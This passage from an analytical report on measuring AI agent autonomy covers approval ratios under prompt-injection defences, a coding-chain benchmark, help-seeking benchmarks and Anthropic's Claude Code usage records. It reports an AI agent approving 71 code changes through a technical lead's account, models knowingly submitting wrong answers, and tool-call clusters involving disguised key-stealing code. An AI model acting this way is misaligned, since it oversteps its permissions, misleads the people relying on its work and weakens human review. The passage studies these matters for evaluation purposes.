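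Comparing the scores stops being fair when the agents complete different tasks. The agent that finished only tasks 1 to 4 would score 100%, well above C, even though C also finished those four without approval and then finished three more.

The AgentDojo results show the same problem. These are the ratios, calculated from the paper's full results.

| Design | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
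| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 39% | 39% | 47% | 49% |
| Basic agent, approval only if the policy check fails | 53% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| FIDES | 89% | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| PRUDENTIA | 69% | 85% | 81% | 91% |

The division did not remove the effect of competence, because the ratio within a row still changes substantially with the model. Under the same security policy, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 lowers the ratio from 89% to 72% under FIDES and raises it from 69% to 91% under PRUDENTIA.

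Under FIDES, GPT-5 completed more tasks than GPT-4o, both overall (78.9% versus 56.3%) and without approval (57.1% versus 50.3%). Its ratio was lower than GPT-4o's because most of the additional tasks needed approval. PRUDENTIA gives the model more opportunity to plan around the policy. GPT-5 probably does this better than GPT-4o, which would explain why its ratio was higher than GPT-4o's there. Competence therefore still affects the ratio, and the scaffold's design can determine whether a better model looks more or less autonomous.

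Researchers could improve the comparison by calculating the ratio only on tasks that both agents complete. An agent would then gain nothing by failing tasks that need approval. Skill at planning around the policy would still affect the ratio, but someone deciding how long to leave the agent alone would probably want the ratio to reflect that skill.

### Twenty coding requests in a row

Some interventions give an agent information it lacked, unlike the approvals in Kolluri and colleagues' experiment, which only allow the agent to continue. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) test how much difference a very small amount of information makes.

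The BOBA-Bench benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made. The agent receives it in a new conversation, along with the code it left after the previous request. It can run the code and write its own tests, and it submits its work when it considers the request finished. A separate program then runs hidden tests based on the developers' own, but the agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request follows whether or not the work passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests that still apply.

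Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 95% of requests given one at a time on sound code, but only 51% of chains. They got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking something that had worked, close to the roughly 36% (0.95²⁰) that the compounding-error formula predicts. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired the damage before the end of the chain.

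Undetected mistakes also made later failures more likely. The same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that contained an undetected mistake than on the developers' code. When the researchers first made sure that an agent's earlier work passed the tests, the agent did nearly as well on its own code as on the developers', with a difference of less than 4 points for every model, so the problem was not that agents write code that is hard to build on. Four models completed no more chains when they were run in three other scaffolds.

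### One message after each failure

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal intervention. After each failed request, they sent the agent one message that verification had failed, without explaining why, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help, so the improvement came from learning that something was wrong. The repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which an agent broke working code.

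The grading program sent these messages, and it always had the right answer. A person would sometimes be wrong, so the researchers also tried rejecting correct work at random. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the gain. A fairly careful human checker could therefore still be useful.

Outside help raised the success rate of an unchanged model, which complicates the manipulation test just as the clerk's corrections did in the accounts office. Kolluri and colleagues found no such effect because the approvals they imagined contained no information about mistakes.

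The number of messages would also be a poor measure of autonomy. In the unsupervised chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84% of requests when it received them and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 66%. One message per failure would mean about three messages per chain for Opus 5.5 and seven for Opus 4.8, ignoring the benefit of repairs. Because the checking rule is the same for both models, the difference in interventions would only reflect the difference in their success rates.

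The count also depends on how much information the helper gives. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the researchers repeated the bare message after each failed repair. One round fixed about 30% of the mistakes and eight rounds fixed between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once fixed about as many as three rounds of the bare message. The same agent would therefore need fewer interventions, and look more autonomous, with a more informative supervisor.

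Replacing the outside check with another agent would not have worked well. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of code to review, half of them correct. The models judged 53% correctly, even though they could write and run their own tests. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. These results are a reason to worry about the financial technology startup where an AI agent approved 71 changes using the technical lead's account. The startup's records would show that each change was reviewed, but a review of this quality adds little protection.

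### Do chains rank the models differently?

If the ability to work unattended were separate from ordinary competence, some models might do well on single requests and badly on chains of requests, or the reverse. BOBA-Bench has three success rates that are relevant to this question.

| Model | Single requests on developers' code | Requests within chains | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
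| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 80.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 75.2% | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 73.2% | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 73.0% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 74.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 71.8% | 45.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 66.2% | 39.2% |

Models rank in nearly the same order on whole chains as on the requests within them, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. The two orders differ only for Fable 5, the two GLM models and GPT-6.1, whose scores are within 1.2 points of one another in both columns. On this evidence, chain completion fails the discriminant test as a measure of whether an agent can be left alone, because it ranks models almost exactly as an ordinary success rate does.

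The two columns agree partly because both come from the same kind of unsupervised run, and a missed request often ruins its chain. The single requests on developers' code are a more independent comparison, and their rank correlation with whole chains is only about 0.2. For example, Astra ranks last on these requests but third on chains, while Kimi K3 ranks joint second on the requests but ninth on chains.

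That low correlation may not show that autonomy is a separate property, because the single-request scores all lie between 93.2% and 96.5%. When scores are this close, small measurement errors could change the models' order. A harder set of single requests would spread the scores out and might bring the two rankings closer together.

There may also be a real difference in skill. Kimi K3 repaired only 8% of newly broken tests by the next request without being told about them, the lowest rate of the ten models, compared with 30% for Opus 5.5. It also broke working code in 43% of its chains, compared with 23% for Opus 5.5. Testing an agent with a single request on sound code can hide such weaknesses, because the agent has no earlier mistakes to find and much less of its own work to damage. But noticing and repairing mistakes is part of self-sufficiency, not of granted autonomy, which was the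 same for all ten models.

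## Tests of whether agents ask for help when they need it

An agent reduces its own autonomy each time it chooses to stop and ask a question, but the number of questions it asks is hard to interpret. Suppose a manager tells three agents to delete a company's inactive customers from a database, without defining "inactive". The first agent finds the company's definition in a policy file. The second assumes the word means 90 days without a purchase and doesn't notice that it is making an assumption. The third notes in its reasoning that the word is unclear, but its developer trained it not to interrupt people, so it also picks 90 days. None of them asks a question, although the first is competent, the second is overconfident and the third has learned to keep quiet. Counts of how often a product such as Claude Code asks for clarification have the same ambiguity.

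A high asking rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may be asking at the wrong times. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used dialogues, some of which contained a phrase that could refer to more than one thing. By default, the model asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none, but in only 26% of the ambiguous ones.

An agent that doesn't ask for help may be capable enough not to need it. Researchers can rule out this explanation by removing information that the task requires and that the agent cannot find by searching. These benchmarks do this and then measure whether the agent asks, whereas Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation measured how much help an agent needs.

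### Hiding information from the agent

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing a value, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database question includes the phrase "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can send questions to a tool that stands in for a human colleague. A language model checks whether each question targets one of the gaps. If it does, the tool returns the missing fact, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

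The score for asking combines two fractions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

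The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, with its scores for asking.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed with gaps, asking allowed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
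| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents passed at most 5% of the time when information was missing and they could not ask for it. They also examined 20 failed database runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 could ask but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of these runs, the model had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, so overconfidence does not explain every failure.

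Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 80% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 77%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passes 38%. Opus 4.6 passed 24% across both kinds of task in the original paper, so a change in the test conditions may have raised all the leaderboard scores, but Fable still passes about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

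In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to delete one or two details from tasks in existing benchmarks. A simulated user answered questions about those details only. These are the results for 100 incomplete software tasks. A task again counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full information | Gap, no asking | Gap, asking allowed | Attempts with a question |
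|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(The first column covers the 75 original tasks, which is how GPT-5.2 can appear to do better with a gap than without one.)

Not asking was sometimes justified, since trial runs had shown that agents could reliably work out the missing detail in 35 of the 100 tasks. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking, so the other three probably missed a lot of useful information that they could have asked for. On a second set of tasks, which required many different tools, all five models asked in at least half of their attempts. Their pass rates were 39% to 47% without asking, 65% to 78% with asking, and 87% to 100% with full information. GPT-5.2 again asked the most, but gained less than half as much per question as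 any other model.

Neither benchmark shows whether an agent can tell an important gap in its information from a trivial one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 43 planning problems, such as routing vans or scheduling staff. An "operator" knows facts that the records lack, and optimization software identifies which of them would change the best plan. In one problem, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. Three of the four models regularly asked the operator questions. Before submitting a first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate.

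When the models had full information, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for missing information, 58% to 98% were impossible. Tang and colleagues did not test the models with asking forbidden, but GLM-5.3 Flash came close to that condition. It asked 0.6 questions per problem, and 98% of its first plans failed.

As a check on the simulated operator, 19 people also played the role in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary language model playing the operator. Benchmarks with very forthcoming simulated users may therefore overstate how well agents recover with help from real users.

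### Do the most capable models ask best?

On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, the models rank in the same order by Ask-F1 as they do with full information. But their full-information scores differ by only seven tasks out of 150, and their Ask-F1 scores range from 22% to 58%. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 did equally well with full information, but GPT-5.4 passed three times as many tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, Gemini ranked first on both measures, but Claude ranked second with full information and last on Ask-F1.

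LHAW's software results show the same pattern. Of the four models, Sonnet did best with full information but gained nothing from being able to ask questions, while GPT-5.2 ranked third and gained the most. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol planned best and asked the most questions. But GLM-5.3 Flash planned better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when both had full information, and it asked roughly a tenth as many questions as DeepSeek did.

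The tasks in HiL-Bench and LHAW were chosen from those that strong models could already do, so the full-information scores, like the scores on single requests in BOBA-Bench, are too close together for a reliable correlation.

Ability and asking for help are more closely related when the models tested differ more in ability. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models search questions that fit both an obscure answer and a famous one, with a simulated user who could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Eight of the models also attempted the questions with all the distinguishing details supplied, and scored between 41% and 72%. The rank correlation between those scores and the share of turns each model spent asking is about 0.7. There were large exceptions, such as GLM-4.5, which got 65% right with the details supplied but asked in only 0.25% of its turns. Asking often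 did not guarantee success, since GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its turns and got 7% right.

All ten models tested in BOBA-Bench, where agents have nobody to ask, also appear on the leaderboard for HiL-Bench, where the work requires asking. The rank correlation between whole chains completed in BOBA-Bench and tasks passed in HiL-Bench is about 0.66. Some of this correlation must come from ordinary skill, because an agent that asks perfect questions still has to write the code. But GPT-6.1 Sol passed 62% of HiL-Bench tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it completed only five percentage points more chains in BOBA-Bench. General competence is unlikely to explain such a large difference in HiL-Bench results.

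Tang and colleagues score each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible to carry out). Their "asking gap" is a model's score when it has to ask for information minus its score with full information. DeepSeek has the smallest gap of the four models, 0.56, just below GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.57, but its plans were worse than GPT-6.1 Sol's in both conditions. Its gap is small partly because it did badly even with full information. The gap therefore does not measure asking alone, and Tang and colleagues point out that it means little unless the full-information score is reported with it.

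### Changing how readily a model asks

The manipulation test is more decisive, because researchers can train a model to ask for help and then check whether its other skills changed. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and questions about financial tables. A typical question left out the year of the requested figure. During training, the model earned one reward for correct answers and another for clarifying questions whose replies made the correct answer more predictable. A third reward, for timing, added 0.3 points when the model asked about an ambiguous question and subtracted 0.3 when it failed to ask about one or asked about a clear one.

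After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Li and colleagues compare this with 0% for the original model, but that figure comes from a prompt that told it to answer immediately. With a prompt that let it choose, the original model asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. Training therefore made the model better at telling when to ask.

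Its general knowledge hardly moved. On 500 questions from each of two trivia benchmarks, which the model had to answer directly, its scores were 56.2 and 25.9, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 before training. Trivia is a narrow check, and the model also got better at the financial questions themselves. A tighter comparison comes from training the same model without the timing reward. It then asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. When it did ask, its answers scored 0.73 instead of 0.77, so a very large change in asking went with a small change in accuracy. (The two versions asked about different questions, so the accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.)

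Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Its Ask-F1 and pass rate both rose. Better asking could raise the pass rate by itself on tasks that are impossible without the answers, so the increase doesn't show that the model became a better programmer. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

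A model may also be able to ask useful questions but ask too few. When Deng and colleagues required GPT-5 to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly under the same rule, so asking too few questions was not its main problem.

### Predicting failure and predicting the benefit of help

An agent that recognizes it will probably fail may still have no good reason to ask for help, because the help may come too late. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using a separate program that monitors an agent and decides whether to let it continue, hand the task to a stronger helper, or quit. Many such monitors estimate the risk of failure and call for help when the risk passes a threshold.

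The paper's example has two cases, each with a 0.82 risk of failure. In Case A the helper can rescue the task, but in Case B the task can no longer be saved. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05.

| | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | −1 | 0.95 | 0 | Hand over |
| Case B | −1 | −1.05 | 0 | Quit |

Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen, averaged over cases. A monitor that hands over both tasks has a regret of 0 in Case A and 1.05 in Case B, an average of about 0.53. One that quits both tasks has an average regret of about 0.48. No rule that uses only the risk score can reach zero regret, because it has to treat the two cases alike.

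Zhang and colleagues measured regret on real runs by replaying agents to the same point in a task and trying each action from there. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51. Regret fell to 0.09 when they instead trained the monitor to predict how well things would turn out if the helper took over, keeping its inputs, learning method and decision procedure the same. They also recalibrated another score, the agent's confidence. Good calibration means that a predicted 70% risk comes true about 70% of the time. Recalibrating cut the score's average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

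The helper in that experiment was a perfect expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the results of handovers called for help in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. The usual failure-triggered monitor called for help in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Gains were smaller on three other benchmarks, and on one of them the difference could have been due to chance. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the same model checked its own work instead of getting outside help, the gain was about 0.03. It rose to 0.13 when the helper supplied the correct answer.

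How often a model should ask for help depends on who would answer. Asking ten questions a day may be sensible if they go to a knowledgeable colleague, but would waste time if the colleague knows less than the model.

### How far asking belongs to the model

If asking for help well were a stable trait, a model that did it well on one kind of work should do it well on another. Trinh and colleagues argue that each model family fails in a characteristic way across both of their domains, databases and software. Their Ask-F1 scores for ten models support this only weakly, because the rank correlation between the two domains is only about 0.35. Kimi K2.6 scored 52% on database tasks and 22% on software tasks.

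A sentence in the prompt can also change how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second.

How often an agent asks for help also depends on its scaffold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models in four scaffolds on tasks with ambiguous or missing information, and found that asking rates varied more between scaffolds than between models. Nearly all of the variation between scaffolds came from one, NullClaw, in which agents asked in 27% of runs. In the other three, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs.

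Readiness to ask for help is still the best candidate for a form of autonomy that belongs to the model and is distinct from competence. Unlike an approval rule, it is at least partly in the model's weights. Li and colleagues changed it greatly with little effect on what the model knew.

How readily a model asks for help is easier to separate from its capability than how well it asks. To ask well, an agent must identify what information is missing, which takes skill. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A useful measure would compare how often a model asks on complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks, with the prompt, scaffold and helper held fixed. The difference between the two rates would mostly reflect how well the model detects missing information, while higher rates on both versions would indicate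 that it asks more readily.

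## Records and surveys of agents in use

Researchers who test a model can hold the prompt, the scaffold and the helper fixed. People who use agents at work choose the model, the job and the approval settings, and often change several of them at once. Records of agents in use therefore show how much freedom people give agents, but not whether people give it because the agents are competent.

### How long Claude Code works between stops

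The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it can see only separate tool calls.

The main measure for Claude Code is turn duration. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so almost all the growth was in the longest 1% of turns. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January.

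Such an extreme percentile depends heavily on who is using the product. Suppose users run a million turns in a week, and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If new users double the number of turns but run none longer than 45 minutes, the top thousandth grows to 2,000 turns and the percentile falls, even though the original users behave as before. Anthropic offers a similar explanation for the decline, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The rise could likewise have come from a small group of users, because 100 enthusiasts with ten long turns each would fill the top thousandth of a million turns.

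An agent may also spend much of a long turn waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* matches Claude Code records with the GitHub activity of Jellyfish's customers, and puts the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes per session. In one of the longest runs, the agent took over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. In another, the agent checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both would count as highly autonomous if autonomy were measured by turn duration.

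### Smooth growth and better models

The length of the longest turns in Anthropic's data grew smoothly, without jumps when the company released new models. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain the increase. It suggests that heavy users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious jobs, and that the product was improving.

This is probably true, but the smooth growth is weak evidence for it. A jump would appear only if users immediately switched to a new model and gave it longer jobs. If they take weeks to discover what it can do, a sudden gain in capability will produce a gradual rise. A better model also shortens turns by finishing a given job sooner, but lengthens them by continuing with jobs at which the previous model would have failed. These effects could cancel out at first, so that turns lengthen only as users bring harder work.

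Improvements to the product also count as gains in capability. If an update to Claude Code helps the agent recover from failed tests, the whole system has become more capable, even with the same model. Anthropic updates the product daily, so these gains would look smooth.

Differences in generation speed also make the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version of the same model, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in Fast Mode.

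Separating the records by model gives a little evidence about whether turns are getting longer because of new models or because of users' growing trust. In Jellyfish Research's data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes for two months. If growing trust alone were lengthening turns, they should have kept getting longer while the model stayed the same. With the next model, Opus 4.7, the longest turns rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish concludes that new models extend how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range. The temporary rise may only reflect enthusiasts trying the new model first and testing it on their biggest jobs.

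The AI newsletter Latent Space reads Anthropic's own chart as showing a recovery, after a dip, when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. That would be a response to a release, which Anthropic had not found earlier, but the evidence is a few days of data from a period when the user base was changing quickly.

When Anthropic releases a model, it could settle much of this by keeping a random half of its users on the old one for a month and comparing the two groups' turn lengths. A difference between the groups would be due to the model, while growth in both would be due to something else, such as trust, harder tasks or a better scaffold.

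Anthropic also draws a stronger conclusion, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. But the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, so they can't establish that models could handle more autonomy than they get.

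### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

In Claude Code, a user can approve each action or let the agent approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Auto-approval directly measures the autonomy users grant, but its rise with experience has several possible causes. Manual approval is the default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether their use of auto-approval changed.

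More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

An extreme example using these interruption rates shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each give Claude 100 prompts, and each prompt leads to ten actions. The new user approves every action, while the experienced user lets Claude act without approval.

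| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1,000 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| All interventions | 1,005 | 9 |

Human involvement has disappeared if it is measured by approvals, but has nearly doubled if it is measured by interruptions. Adding the two counts doesn't help, because almost all of the total is approvals, many of which may have been given by reflex. Neither count shows how closely anyone was watching, since an experienced user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching at all.

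The trends in auto-approval and interruptions may come from different sessions. If over 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approval, many of the interruptions could have happened in the nearly 60% that do not. Anthropic takes the combination as a sign of active monitoring. Counting interruptions in auto-approved sessions alone would test this more directly.

People also interrupt Claude for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue by themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements.

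Jellyfish Research uses a different rate, the share of a turn's time in which a person is involved. It calls supervision low if that share is 30% or less. By this standard, 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Most of that difference could come from dividing by the turn's length. If a person spends two minutes on every turn, a three-minute turn is 67% supervised and an hour-long turn is 3% supervised.

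Approval counts will become harder to interpret as software takes over approvals. In the coding tool Cursor, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit damage) already cover many actions, and an AI classifier allows or blocks others. A product update could therefore reduce human approvals without any change in users' trust. The classifier can also be inconsistent, and Cursor looked for cases that it allowed in, for example, six runs out of ten and blocked in the other four. When an AI reviewer decides what an agent may do, the agent's granted autonomy depends partly on the reviewer's competence.

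### When Claude stops itself

Anthropic counted how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did.

An agent that recognizes its limits should behave this way, but the rate alone can't establish that Claude recognizes its own. The help-seeking benchmarks showed that models can ask often but about the wrong things. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude stops.

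The reasons for stopping also varied. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify something vague in 13%, to request passwords or other access in 12%, and to request approval in 11%. The last two reasons concern what the agent may do, and the others mostly concern what it knows or what the user wants. A change in the overall rate of stopping could come from any of them.

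Human interventions in Claude Code sessions at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. As with other intervention counts, the fall could reflect looser permissions, a better agent or both.

On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on a long job, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

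### A million tool calls, scored by Claude

To compare actions across thousands of API customers, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Claude read each call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It gave low autonomy scores when the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions and high scores when the agent appeared to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant an error could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster.

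| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks on whether a system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The routine checks score as high for autonomy as the disguised code, though they presumably require much less skill, so the autonomy score doesn't seem to measure only competence. But Anthropic did not rate capability on the same scale, so there is no correlation between the two to use in a discriminant test.

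The scores are rough because Anthropic did not define each level and left Claude to use its general judgement. Anthropic recommends using them only to compare actions with one another. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying customer data, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. In a manual check of one related classification, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the estimate that 73% of tool calls have a human in the loop is probably too high. The check provides little evidence about whether an autonomy score of 8 means more independence than a 6.

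Claude also had no access to the customers' wider systems. An action that looked independent may have gone to a human reviewer afterwards, and an apparent data theft may have been a security test. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters were tests. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, partly because a long coding job produces many calls, each of which could be sampled separately.

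These data can't support the prediction test either, because the risk scores are Claude's estimates of what could go wrong, based on the same text as the autonomy scores. If a phrase such as "run without asking" raised both scores, they would correlate even if more autonomous agents caused no more harm than less autonomous ones. The test would need to compare the autonomy scores with a separate record of errors or damage.

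### Ratings in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, rates autonomy separately from task complexity and success. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from its consumer service, Claude.ai, and a million API exchanges, all from one week in November 2025. Claude rated each for autonomy from 1 to 5, estimated how long a person would need for the task, and judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic compared the new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that the new ratings are directionally accurate.

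Two kinds of request on Claude.ai show that the ratings can come apart.

| | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Time a person would need | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Successful conversations | 61% | 78% |

Users left about as many decisions to Claude in software tasks as in the comparison tasks, but the software tasks were longer and failed more often. Across all tasks on Claude.ai, autonomy rose slightly with complexity, measured by the years of schooling someone would need to understand the request. Autonomy was lower on the API at every level of complexity. Users in countries with higher Claude use per person tended to give it less autonomy and shorter tasks, but neither relationship was statistically significant among US states.

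These results suggest that the autonomy rating measures something beyond complexity. It measures how many decisions a request leaves to Claude, which is narrower than freedom from human involvement. Translating a paragraph into French gets a low rating because the text largely determines the answer. A program that translated 10,000 documents overnight with nobody present would presumably also get a low rating, although it would be highly autonomous in the ordinary sense.

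The Index also shows how human involvement can affect apparent capability. Claude's success rate fell below 50% for API tasks that would take a person more than about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where users can correct Claude as it works, extrapolating the trend line puts that point at about 19 hours. Anthropic warns that users choose which tasks to bring and that the two services attract different work. Still, a success rate from ordinary conversations measures the user and Claude together.

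In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude.ai users were granting more autonomy by February, three months later, while their requests had become simpler. The schooling needed to understand the requests fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need fell by about two minutes. These changes are small, and the mix of users also changed, with less coursework and more personal use.

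The March edition also reports that people who had used Claude.ai for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work on it with Claude in stages. Their success rate was about 5 percentage points higher, or 4 after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, type of use and country. On Claude Code, by contrast, more experienced users auto-approved more. The two measures are different, since a user can auto-approve every command and still revise the work repeatedly. But a regulator could not assume that experienced users always grant more autonomy.

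### The same model in two products

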